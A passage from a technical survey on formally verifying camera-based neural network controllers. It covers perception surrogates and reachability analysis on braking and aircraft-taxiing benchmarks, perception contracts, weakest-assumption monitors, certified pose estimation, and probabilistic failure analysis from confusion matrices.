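g(s, Z) = { g(s, z) : z in Z }

With the surrogate in place of the camera, the loop becomes

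x(k+1) = D( x(k), C( g( x(k), z(k) ) ) )

The surrogate g is usually a neural network, so an engineer can join it to the controller C to form one larger network. In the grey version of the braking benchmark, the joined network has six inputs (the distance, the speed and four latent variables), while the controller alone has 1,025 (1,024 pixels and the speed). The engineer can then specify the input set in metres, for instance all distances between 20 and 21 m, and a network verifier can bound the braking command over that set.

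Katz and colleagues developed this approach for the taxiing aircraft, using a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). A cGAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images for given states, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real images. They trained the cGAN on 10,000 flight-simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. The generator had two latent variables, meant to capture how the centreline dashes shift in the image as the aircraft moves along the runway.

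The first generator had convolutional layers, which most verifiers at the time could not handle, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network to imitate it. They also tried training a simple generator directly against the discriminator, but it seemed to produce only views from between the dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered other views. Even the better generator often produced flawed images when a latent variable was near the end of its range. They therefore cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which also reduced the set of images that their proof covers.

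The proof, over a grid of 16,384 cells, shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. If it starts within 10 degrees of the right heading, it also reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

### One step of the braking car

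A single step of the braking benchmark shows how such a proof works. Suppose that the distance is between 20 and 21 m and the speed between 10 and 10.5 m/s. Suppose also that the verifier has bounded the joined network and found that the braking command u is between 0.3 and 0.6 for every state in this box and every z in Z. (These ranges are invented.) It follows that

- the deceleration, 2.53 + 5.40u, is between 4.15 and 5.77 m/s²
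- the new distance is between 20 − 0.05 × 10.5 = 19.475 m and 21 − 0.05 × 10 = 20.5 m
- the new speed is between 10 − 0.05 × 5.77 = 9.7115 m/s and 10.5 − 0.05 × 4.15 = 10.2925 m/s

The new box contains every state the surrogate car can reach in one step. The verifier then bounds the braking command over the new box and repeats the calculation. If the highest possible speed falls to zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive, the car is safe from every state in the original box. If the lowest possible distance reaches zero first, the result is inconclusive.

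### Why the boxes grow

The new box also contains states that the car cannot reach. For example, one corner represents a distance of 19.475 m and a speed of 9.7115 m/s. To be at 19.475 m, the car must have started the step at 10.5 m/s, and from that speed it cannot slow to less than 10.2115 m/s in one step. The next step starts from the whole box, including the unreachable states, so the error accumulates.

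The first box measured 1 m by 0.5 m/s. If the command stayed between 0.3 and 0.6, the box would measure about 2.27 m by 2.12 m/s after 20 steps, or one second. It can grow faster than this, because a larger box contains more varied images, which can produce a wider range of commands. Part of the growth is real, since different images can produce different commands, but the verifier cannot separate this part from the error.

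Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, measured the sources of error in four simulated control tasks. The bounds on the surrogate and controller caused 67 to 78 per cent of the excess width on average, and 83 to 96 per cent for the largest boxes. The equations of motion caused the rest.

Rounding to a grid adds another error. Cai and colleagues divide the braking car's states into cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s and, after each step, replace the computed box with all the cells it touches. A car almost 60 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s slows by at least 0.1265 m/s per step even without braking, so it stops within three steps, after travelling less than 3 cm. But in the first step it may move 1.5 cm, which is enough to touch the next cell. The verifier then treats that whole cell as reachable,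 including its highest speed, and the error repeats in the next step. In the analysis, the car can therefore keep moving slowly for the full 60 m and hit the obstacle. When Cai and colleagues analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe.

### Splitting, unrolling and working backwards

The simplest remedy is to split a box into smaller ones, as network verifiers do with their inputs. But the amount of computation rises quickly with the number of state variables, because halving a box in every dimension produces four boxes for two variables and sixteen for four.

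Geng and colleagues therefore split along one dimension at a time. For each dimension, they cut the box in half, simulate a run from the centre of each half, and add up the differences between the commands in the two runs. They then split along the dimension with the largest total. In one task, a cart must balance a pole, and the image shows the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds. A rule that considers only the current image never splits along the cart's speed, although that speed changes later images. This rule left 86 per cent of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds. Halving all four dimensions left 22 per cent, and Geng and colleagues' rule left 8 per cent. On a braking task with four variables, their rule again did best but left 56 per cent undecided.

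Splitting cannot make up for bounds that are too loose. On a pendulum task, more than 68,000 attempts with plain interval bounds proved nothing, while about 7,500 attempts with linear bounds settled 77 per cent of the starting states.

Unrolling joins several time steps into one large network, with a copy of the surrogate, controller and equations of motion for each step. The verifier bounds the final state directly in terms of the first, so it keeps track of which speeds go with which distances and rounds to the grid less often. Cai and colleagues tested this on the taxiing aircraft by counting the cells it could still occupy after it had settled near the centreline. The method of Katz and colleagues gave 661 cells, a one-step analysis that kept the link between state and command gave 383, and unrolling two steps gave 240. The analysis took about 51 hours of computation for one step and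 3,955 for two.

On the grey braking benchmark, unrolling two steps proved 384 of the 10,000 cells safe, and three steps proved 2,669. Cai and colleagues also slowed the controller from twenty images a second to ten, which cut the share of undecided cells from 38.7 to 7.4 per cent, and then to five, which cut it to 3.5 per cent. The slower controllers performed slightly worse, with simulations finding a crash from 1.7 and 4.4 per cent more cells. They were easier to verify because the car's state changes more in each step, so the rounding error matters less. Since a controller can be easier to verify and still perform worse, the proof rate is a poor way to choose between two designs.

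Akinwande and colleagues combine forward analysis with backward analysis, which starts from the collision, as Bak and Tran's search did for ACAS Xu. They compute the forward boxes up to an intermediate step, then use backward analysis to show that no state in the last box can lead to a collision in the remaining time. The forward boxes therefore do not have to stay small for the whole run.

### Geometric models and world models

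If a scene is simple enough, geometry can replace the learned generator. In an ideal camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a runway 30 m wide and 1,000 m away appears 30 pixels wide. If the distance is between 990 and 1,010 m, the width is between 29.7 and 30.3 pixels. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses this kind of geometry to relate an aircraft's position during landing to the controller's input. The closed-loop problem then becomes a series of robustness checks that ordinary network verifiers can perform.

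In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) extend the idea to scenes in which several objects move differently. They separate the picture into objects, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, and describe how each one rotates or shifts when the state changes. They compute linear bounds on each pixel's value over the given range of states, and then combine the objects into one picture. Their images have up to 100 by 100 colour pixels. Bounding one image of the jointed pendulum took 26 seconds at that size and 2.3 seconds at 10 by 10 pixels. The computed sets were also looser for the largest images, possibly because the controllers trained on them behave less predictably.

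The bounds contain every image that the geometric model can produce, and they avoid the error that a learned generator would introduce. But the method requires scenes that split into separate objects with known movements, so it suits a pendulum on a plain background better than a road with trees, shadows and other cars.

Geng and colleagues keep the learned generator but remove its latent variables. They call the result a deterministic world model. A world model is a network that learns to generate observations of an environment, and theirs produces exactly one 96-by-96 greyscale image for each state. They argue that a cGAN's latent variables harm verification because they have no physical meaning, so the verifier has to allow a wide range of values and considers images that the camera would never record. The deterministic model gave bounds on the STL margin that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower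 than those from a cGAN.

Their controllers are end-to-end, so there is no distance estimate to compare with the truth. The surrogate is instead trained to produce images that lead to the same command as the real ones. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, a surrogate trained without this requirement produced accurate images, but the average error in the command was 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1. With the requirement, the error fell to 0.018, although the images were slightly less accurate. Resemblance to real images is therefore an unreliable measure of a surrogate's quality. However, a surrogate trained this way is fitted to one controller and may need retraining for another.

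A model with one image per state contains no variation in lighting or weather, so a proof based on it doesn't cover such variation. Akinwande and colleagues add some variation with a stochastic world model, whose latent variables are physical quantities. In their colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent variable is the sun's height, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof then covers a range of conditions that an engineer can understand, whereas a range of ±0.01 for a cGAN's latent variable has no clear meaning. The proof still does not cover rain, fog or a different obstacle.

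In the model, the sun's height can change at every step, so the sun can jump from the horizon to overhead and back within a tenth of a second. This makes the proof harder than necessary but does not weaken it, because the proof still covers every sequence in which the sun stays still.

| Surrogate | Used by | Image size in pixels | What can vary in one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator (cGAN) | Katz and colleagues | 8 × 16, grey | Two latent variables without physical units |
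| Image generator (cGAN) | Cai and colleagues | 32 × 32, grey or colour | Four latent variables without physical units |
| Geometric model | Estornell and colleagues | Up to 100 × 100, colour | Nothing |
| Deterministic world model | Geng and colleagues | 96 × 96, grey | Nothing |
| Stochastic world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 32 × 32, colour | The sun's height |

### Results on the braking benchmark

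The braking benchmark allows a direct comparison of verifiers, because two groups analysed the same grey surrogate and controller at 20 images a second:

| Surrogate | Verifier | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cGAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey cGAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

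Of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues left undecided, all but one turned out to be safe. Loose bounds, not the surrogate car's behaviour, therefore prevented a proof.

Most of the unsafe cells are little help in judging the network. At full braking the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. Even immediate full braking would come too late in about 32 per cent of the grid, and the unsafe cells make up about 35 per cent. Most of the unsafe cells therefore contain at least one starting state from which the car would crash even with a perfect network.

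Akinwande and colleagues first simulate thousands of runs from each cell to look for a crash. They then try to prove the remaining cells safe, using methods that need more and more computation. Forward analysis proved 2,208 cells safe, tuning the bounds and splitting the cells added 551, and backward analysis added 3,774. Unrolling, which produced all of Cai and colleagues' proofs, added only three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why. More than 80 per cent of the grid took 160 GPU-hours, and the last cells took about 880.

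The two groups' computing times are only roughly comparable. The 374 GPU-hours are a total over several different machines, and Cai and colleagues link this figure to the version with ten images a second.

Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells in the colour benchmark. They estimate that analysing the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. The colour result also uses a perception network that is easier to verify than the one in the published benchmark, because the published network contains attention layers. These layers, the main component of transformers, weight information from different parts of the image against each other, and verifiers cannot bound them efficiently.

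To measure the computation required, Akinwande and colleagues spent about ten GPU-hours on proofs for each of three perception networks, using the same part of the grid. They completed 120 proofs for a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters, or one every five minutes, and 55 for an attention network of similar size. For the published attention network, which has 1.73 million parameters, they completed only 10, or about one an hour. Yet its average error in estimating the distance was 17 cm, compared with 38 cm for the other two, so a manufacturer that chose its network for ease of proof would, in this case, have chosen a less accurate one.

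Verification with attention layers is possible at a lower image rate. Cai and colleagues proved 5,707 cells safe for a colour version running at ten images a second, but the proofs took about 3,609 hours of computation.

### What the proof covers

The theorem guarantees that the surrogate car stops before the obstacle from every state in a cell marked safe and for every sequence of latent variables in Z, but it does not cover the real camera.

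The result would carry over to the real car if, in every state, the generated images could lead the controller to issue every command that real images could. Every run of the real car would then also be a run of the surrogate car, if the equations of motion were right. None of these studies proves that this condition holds for a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues and Geng and colleagues used only experiments to assess how closely their surrogates resemble the original cameras.

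Katz and colleagues measured how far each of their training images is from the closest image the generator can produce. Small distances are encouraging but not sufficient, since a network's outputs may differ for two nearly identical images. A local robustness proof around the generated images would bound the network's output for any real image within a chosen distance of them. Katz and colleagues leave this combination to future work.

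For the grey braking benchmark, the cGAN's images are a poor match for frames from a driving simulator. Akinwande and colleagues found a typical pixel error of 0.186 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 47 of 255 brightness levels. The cGAN reproduced the average brightness but lost much of the scene's structure. The comparison may be unfair to the cGAN, because its training images are not public and may have shown different conditions. Still, the only version of the benchmark that anyone has fully resolved uses this cGAN. The colour world model had a lower error, 0.118, but its training and test images also came from a simulator.

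A smaller gap is that Akinwande and colleagues compute their bounds with ordinary rounded arithmetic and do not claim that the results hold despite rounding errors in the bounding software.

A surrogate also cannot represent conditions that were missing from its training images. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. Fremont and colleagues found that Boeing's larger taxiing network consistently failed in early-morning light. If a surrogate could not generate early-morning images, a verifier using it could have proved that system safe despite these failures.

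## Deriving the network's requirement from the system's property

A closed-loop proof with a perception surrogate covers only one network, so the verifier has to start again whenever the developers retrain it. Engineers can instead start by analysing the rest of the loop to find which perception errors it tolerates. This gives them a safety-relevant specification for the network, stated in metres and degrees instead of pixels.

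This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers verify each part of a system under an assumption about the other parts. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, divide the loop into M₁, the controller and the physical process, and M₂, the camera and the network. P is the safety property, and A is an assumption about the estimates that M₁ receives. The rule is

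if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P

Established tools can check the premise about M₁, which contains only conventional code and equations of motion. The difficulty with images affects only the premise about M₂. The region of uncertainty in the braking studies was an early form of this idea, since it identified the starting conditions under which classification errors matter.

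### Which errors a loop tolerates

Suppose that a vehicle is x metres from the centre of its lane, and the network estimates this distance as x + e, where e is the error. At each step, the controller moves the vehicle back by half the estimate:

x′ = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e

The vehicle starts within 1 m of the centre and must stay there. Since |x′| is at most 0.5|x| + 0.5|e|, an error of at most 1 m in either direction is always safe. An engineer could therefore require |e| ≤ 1 in every state, and no larger uniform bound would work. At x = 1, for example, an error of −1.1 leads to x′ = 1.05.

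This requirement is stricter than necessary, because x′ lies between −1 and 1 exactly when

x − 2 ≤ e ≤ x + 2

At x = 1, errors from −1 to +3 are harmless. With an error of +3, the network reports 4 m and the controller moves the vehicle back by 2 m to −1, just inside the limit. An error of −1.1 is much smaller, but it makes the network report that the vehicle is on the other side of the centre, so the controller steers it away from the centre. Whether an error is tolerable depends on the state and on the error's direction, which an average error in metres does not capture.

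This is the weakest condition that guarantees the property, because if the error falls outside this range in any state the vehicle visits, the vehicle violates the property at the next step.

One step is enough in this example because the vehicle has no momentum. The braking car from the earlier example needs 25 m to stop, so when it is 24 m from the obstacle, it has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. Engineers therefore look for an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once it is inside. For this car, the invariant could contain the states from which it can still stop in time, and the network's errors must never take the car out of that set.

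The requirement inherits any weakness in the property. A network that always reports zero has an error of −x, which is within the permitted range in every state. The vehicle then stays where it started and never moves towards the centre. To prevent this, an engineer might require progress, but this greatly reduces the tolerance near the centre:

| Position x | Errors that keep the vehicle within 1 m | Errors that also keep it from moving farther out |
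|---|---|---|
| 1 m | −1 to 3 m | −1 to 3 m |
| 0.5 m | −1.5 to 2.5 m | −0.5 to 1.5 m |
| 0.1 m | −1.9 to 2.1 m | −0.1 to 0.3 m |
| 0 m | −2 to 2 m | 0 only |

Even the right-hand column allows the network that always reports zero. Requiring the vehicle to move closer to the centre at every step would exclude that network, but no real network is accurate enough to meet this requirement near the centre, so the engineer would have to exempt a small zone there.

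### Perception contracts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract as a function M that assigns to each state x a set M(x) of estimates. It must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment under consideration, the network's actual estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the closed loop keeps its safety property even if the controller receives an arbitrary estimate from M(x) at each step.

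Enlarging the set M(x) makes conformance easier to meet but correctness harder. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, any network conforms, but the loop will almost certainly fail. In the example above, the largest correct contract is the interval from 2x − 2 to 2x + 2. If the network is always within 0.3 m of the truth, it also conforms to the interval from x − 0.3 to x + 0.3, and any contract between these two would prove the vehicle safe.

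The conformance condition only has to hold in states that the system can reach. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may look circular, because the network's estimates help determine which states the system can reach, but a very rough overestimate of those states is enough.

Checking correctness requires no images, so the network's size does not matter. If the developers retrain the network, they only have to check conformance again.

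### Lane keeping

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) constructs sets of this kind for a simulated electric car. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each image, and further software estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The controller steers according to the sum of the angle and a term that grows with the distance. The car starts within 1.2 m of the centre and 15 degrees of the lane's direction, and must stay within 2 m of the centre.

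The researchers divided these starting states into cells, for instance 0.3 m by 3 degrees, and collected at least 300 simulated images for each cell. They then fitted a linear function that predicts the network's estimate from the true distance and angle. This function accounts for systematic errors, so if LaneNet usually places the car 10 cm too far left in some cell, the centre of M(x) moves by the same amount.

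The safety requirement determines the size of M(x). An optimization program searches for the smallest distance from the predicted estimate at which another estimate could make the car violate the invariant from some state in the cell. M(x) is a disc around the predicted estimate with a radius just below that distance, so the contract is correct by construction. Hsieh and colleagues also confirmed this by running CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, on code for the controller and the car's motion.

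Hsieh and colleagues measured the share of the network's estimates on new simulated images that fell inside the discs, but did not prove conformance. With the finest division, into 160 cells, the share exceeded 90 per cent in several cells. Elsewhere it was low, especially when the car was near the centre and pointing straight ahead. The permitted error shrank to zero there because the invariant required that the sum the controller uses never grow in size (see the last row of the table above). They consider this less of a problem because the car is then where it should be.

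The share was also low when the car was on one side of the lane but pointing towards the other. The angle and distance terms then cancel, so their sum is almost zero even though the car is off centre. Replacing the sum with the distance alone moved the cells with a low share to a band along the centre of the lane. A low share can therefore result from the choice of invariant rather than from a bad network.

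Smaller cells gave better results, partly because each disc must be safe for the worst state in its cell. Restricting the test images to two-lane roads also helped. But a disc cannot cover all the safe errors when the tolerance is larger in one direction. At x = 1 in the example above, a symmetric interval around the true value can extend only 1 m each way, so it excludes the harmless errors between 1 and 3 m.

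A second study, of a robot that drives between rows of corn, showed almost the same patterns. The robot hits the plants if it is more than 0.228 m off centre, and its network becomes highly inaccurate if the robot points more than 30 degrees away from the row. The paper's formula for the unsafe states joins these conditions with "and", so a robot that hits the plants while pointing within 30 degrees of the row would count as safe. This is presumably a mistake, since the text describes each outcome as undesirable on its own.

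In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) developed algorithms that synthesize contracts for a lane-tracking car and a crop-row robot. They report that the contracts generalized well to test images from runs of the two systems. The contracts are decision trees, which can divide the states wherever the tolerance changes, without a fixed grid.

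### Landing and drone racing

Hsieh and colleagues made their contract correct and then measured how well the network conformed to it. In two flight studies, Li and colleagues instead start by choosing a level of conformance. They then use data to learn a contract that the network meets at that level, and check whether the loop is safe.

In the first study, an aircraft descends towards a runway along a 3-degree slope, starting 2,300 m away. A neural network and a classical vision algorithm together estimate its position and orientation from camera images. In the second, a drone flies through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulator. The aircraft model has 6 state variables and the drone model has 12, compared with 3 for the lane-keeping car. Li and colleagues write that both perception systems are well beyond what network verifiers can handle.

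Their algorithm samples states and environments, runs the perception system on each, and fits M(x) to the results. The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured share is likely to be from the true one:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap and δ is the probability of exceeding it. For 95 per cent conformance with a gap of one percentage point and 99.9 per cent confidence, the algorithm needs 34,539 samples and must fit a contract that contains 96 per cent of them. The inequality applies only if the contract was fixed before the samples were drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples, so a strict guarantee would require a fresh set.

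If the loop is unsafe under the resulting contract, the algorithm narrows the set of environments. One bad condition, such as a sun low on the horizon, can enlarge M(x) for every flight, because the contract has to cover all environments. Without that condition, the contract may become small enough to prove the loop safe. The search ends with either a set of environments in which the contract is sufficient to prove the requirement or a counterexample. This result depends on the assumption that the contract approaches the network's actual output as the environments narrow to a single one.

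Li and colleagues found environments in which they could prove the requirement for both aircraft, and they also found counterexamples for the landing system. The method can therefore help engineers choose the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to operate. The proofs still depend on conformance, which the researchers checked only by sampling.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adds the requirement that the system make progress toward its goal. It measures the system's distance from the goal with a Lyapunov function, which must decrease as the system runs. In the lane example, this requirement would exclude the network that always reports zero.

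### Weakest assumptions for the taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the weakest assumption, which describes the outputs of every network that would keep the loop safe, whereas a contract learned from data describes one network. Their case study is a taxiing system like TaxiNet, in which the aircraft must not leave the taxiway.

They model the controller and the aircraft as a machine with a finite number of states, and their algorithm then works as follows:

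1. Add an error state, which the machine enters when it violates the property.
2. Hide every event that the assumption is not allowed to mention.
3. Group the runs that now look the same. If any run in a group reaches the error state, treat the whole group as an error.
4. Permit any sequence that the machine can never produce, since it does no harm.
5. Remove the error state. The remaining sequences are the weakest assumption.

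A small invented example shows how much the derived requirement depends on what the algorithm hides. An aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right of a taxiway. If the network reports "right", the controller moves the aircraft one position to the left. If the network reports "left", the controller moves it one position to the right. If the network reports "centre", the aircraft stays where it is. The aircraft leaves the taxiway if it moves right from the right position or left from the left position.

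If the assumption can refer to the true position, it only has to rule out reporting "left" when the aircraft is on the right and "right" when it is on the left. All other errors are harmless. A second algorithm turns the assumption into rules for single images, such as "if the aircraft is on the right, the network must report 'right' or 'centre'". Developers can use these rules to train and test the network on labelled images that don't have to form a sequence.

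The weakest assumption can also serve as a run-time monitor that checks the network's estimates during operation. The aircraft relies on the network because it does not know its true position, so the monitor's assumption can be stated only in terms of the estimates. This works well if the aircraft starts in the centre, because the monitor can then work out the position from earlier estimates. Two estimates of "left" in a row would take the aircraft off the taxiway, so the monitor raises an alarm at the second.

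If the aircraft may start in any of the three positions, an estimate of "left" could be fatal from one position and "right" from another. The algorithm therefore forbids both and permits only "centre", repeated forever. An aircraft on the right would set off an alarm immediately, even with a perfect network. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the assumption can only become more restrictive as it mentions fewer kinds of event. In some systems, it permits no sequence of estimates.

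They use measured error rates to calculate how likely a network is to violate the assumption. The next section covers similar probabilistic questions. A monitor also needs a safe response to an alarm, which depends on how the whole system operates.

### Correcting the estimates

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a contract in reverse because the true state is unknown. Given an estimate y, they consider every state x for which the contract's set of allowed estimates, M(x), contains y. If the network conforms to the contract, the true state must be one of these. The controller then acts as if the system were in the riskiest of them. For example, if a network estimates a gap of 40 m and the contract allows this estimate for true gaps of 32 to 45 m, the car behaves as if the gap were 32 m. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*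 (2023) proposed a similar mapping from an estimate to its possible error.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays safe if the network conforms and if any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one. The second condition makes sense for braking, since braking hard enough for a 32 m gap is also hard enough for a 45 m gap. It is harder to meet for steering. A sharp left turn may keep a car at the right edge of its lane from leaving the lane but would take a car at the left edge out of it, although both cars are equally far from the centre.

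The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. They combined three road shapes, six weather conditions and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With its actual networks, YOLOv8n for vehicles and LaneNet for lanes, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. In the other 45, which had varying amounts of rain and fog, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

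The correction made 33 of these 45 scenarios safe, or 73 per cent, and the nine clear-weather scenarios remained safe. The results differed widely between the steering controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

All three used the same networks and correction model on the same roads in the same weather, so the car's safety depended on the controller as well as on the accuracy of perception.

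The corrected car took on average 2.8 per cent longer to finish the 33 scenarios than it did with perfect perception, so it did not become safe just by driving very slowly or stopping.

Miao and colleagues trained a small neural network on about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states to predict the possible states directly, instead of deriving the reversed contract from M. In new scenarios, the predicted set contained the true state for 91.2 per cent of the data. Correction still failed in 12 scenarios, more than a quarter of those that needed it. The logs of these failures showed that the true state had fallen outside the predicted set, so the theorem did not apply.

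### Checking conformance

A contract gives the network a precise specification: its estimate must lie in M(x). Developers can test this wherever they know the true state. A simulator always provides that state, and a more accurate sensor often can on a real vehicle. But a proof of conformance must cover every image the camera could record.

None of the groups above proves this. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of the network and camera infeasible, and Hsieh and colleagues rely on statistical evidence. Miao and colleagues write that any method that learns the contract from data will have the same problem.

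A verifier could try to prove, using a perception surrogate, that the estimate stays within the contract for all distances in a range, such as 20 to 21 m. It could check each range separately, so errors would not accumulate from one time step to the next. But this proof would not cover the real camera either.

### Building the bound into the network

In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) try to guarantee an error bound by restricting the task and the network's design. Their network estimates a camera's pose (its position and orientation) relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or runway markings. The image is purely black and white, so the laws of perspective determine which pixels the object covers from any pose. The researchers build these laws into an image generator that needs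 no training, and use its images to train the pose network.

They then test the network on a grid of poses and extend the result to the poses in between:

error ≤ (η + δ)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

In this formula, ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the distance between neighbouring grid points. Two poses that produce the same image can be at most δ apart. L₁ limits how quickly the image changes with the pose, and L₂ limits how quickly the estimate changes with the image. The researchers keep L₂ small by limiting the network's weights during training.

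For a road sign, the grid contained about 1.6 million poses, and the largest position error was 375.4 mm. With η = 50 mm, δ = 0, L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0.1651, the position bound is 50 × 1.1651 + 375.4 = 433.7 mm. The orientation bound is 21.8 degrees. For a scale model of runway markings, the bounds are 2,033 mm for position and 31.5 degrees for orientation.

These bounds hold only if the whole object is visible and the number of wrong pixels is limited, which rules out a large obstruction or a global change in lighting. Other objects in the scene must be far enough from the target for a filter to remove most of their pixels. The bounds also don't cover orientations from which a symmetrical object would look the same.

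The proof also has gaps. The researchers set δ to zero because no two poses on the grid produced the same image, but they did not check the poses in between. They also used L₁ = 1 without deriving it. No finite value of L₁ is strictly correct, because a black pixel can turn white after an arbitrarily small movement. A different argument might repair this, but as it stands the bound is conditional on both assumptions.

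The runway bound is also too loose to be useful. The camera is between 1.2 and 4 m from the markings and at most 0.6 m off centre in each of the other two directions. A network that always output the middle of this region, whatever the image, would be wrong by at most about 1.64 m or 20 degrees in Euclidean norm. The trained network's median errors are far smaller, at 128 mm and 2.5 degrees, but the guarantee does not reflect this. The road sign bounds are more informative, since always outputting the middle could be wrong by 0.82 m or 45 degrees.

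The certified network is also less accurate in typical cases than conventional geometric methods. On the road sign, its median position error was 57.3 mm, compared with 3.7 mm for one of the best of these methods. But that method failed to return a usable pose for 16 per cent of the images, and its orientation error reached 66 degrees. The certified network always returned a pose, and its orientation error never exceeded 12 degrees in the same test.

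Santa Cruz and colleagues do not connect their network to a controller. To turn their bound into a perception contract, engineers would still have to show that a particular vehicle stays safe when its position estimate is wrong by up to 434 mm and its orientation by up to 21.8 degrees.

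## From perception error rates to the probability of system failure

A perception contract must allow every error the network might make, however rare. This often makes a proof impossible, especially for classifiers. If a classifier misses a pedestrian in one out of a thousand images taken from 20 m, the contract has to allow "no pedestrian" at 20 m. The verifier must then consider a run in which the classifier misses the pedestrian in every frame and the car never brakes, so the proof fails, just as it would for a classifier that missed every pedestrian.

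Engineers can distinguish these two classifiers by measuring how often each error occurs and calculating the probability that the system violates its property. With this approach, they no longer claim that a violation is impossible.

### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

A confusion matrix counts how often a network gives each estimate for each true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed such matrices for Boeing's TaxiNet from 11,108 labelled images. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands across the taxiway and its heading into three ranges, where "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees of the centreline's direction. The results for heading were:

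| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet's overall accuracy for heading is 70 per cent, but it recognises 96 per cent of left headings and only 52 per cent of right headings. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference.

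These percentages then replace the camera and the network in the model. Let α(y | s) be the measured probability of estimate y when the true state is s. The controller responds to y with an action, and the action moves the aircraft to a new state s′. The probability of moving from s to s′ is therefore

P(s → s′) = the sum of α(y | s) over all estimates y that lead from s to s′

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Let h_k(s) be the probability of failing within k steps from state s. It equals 1 if s is the failure state, and h₀(s) is 0 for every other state. For these other states,

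h_k(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · h_{k−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Tools called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM, do this calculation and can handle more complicated temporal-logic properties.

The published probabilities are enough to calculate the shortest route off the taxiway by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. Because of errors in the estimates, the controller goes straight on with a probability of only 61 per cent. It turns left with a probability of 12 per cent and right with 27 per cent. A right turn takes the aircraft one band to the right, heading right. The controller should now correct this, but with a probability of 0.199 it goes straight on, into the outermost band. With a probability of 0.172 it goes straight on again, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. This route has a probability of

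0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091

The same route on the left has a probability of 0.00006. The aircraft therefore has a 0.9 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps, almost always on the right. Readers could not work out the size or direction of this risk from the 70 per cent accuracy alone.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a run-time guard, which rejects an image if the values inside the network match patterns associated with large errors. The system then takes another image, and stops trying after ten rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82 per cent of the images, and heading accuracy on these was 76 per cent. With the guard, the same hand calculation gives a 0.4 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps. The risk falls by more than half because the guard also cuts the most harmful error, mistaking a right heading for a left one, from 10.7 to 4.8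 per cent.

### Misses in a row

All these calculations assume that the network's errors in successive frames are independent given the aircraft's state. Păsăreanu and colleagues list independently drawn images among their assumptions, but successive images from a camera in operation are very similar.

Suppose that a network misses an obstacle in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.1³ = 0.001. If they are fully correlated, so that the network misses the obstacle either in every frame or in none, the probability is 0.1, a hundred times higher. Most real cases probably lie in between. If q is the probability of a miss immediately after another miss, the probability of n misses in a row is 0.1 · qⁿ⁻¹. The braking car with the latched brake, described earlier, crashed only if its network missed the obstacle in 38 consecutive frames:

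| Probability q of a miss after a miss | Three misses in a row | 38 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.001 | 10⁻³⁸ |
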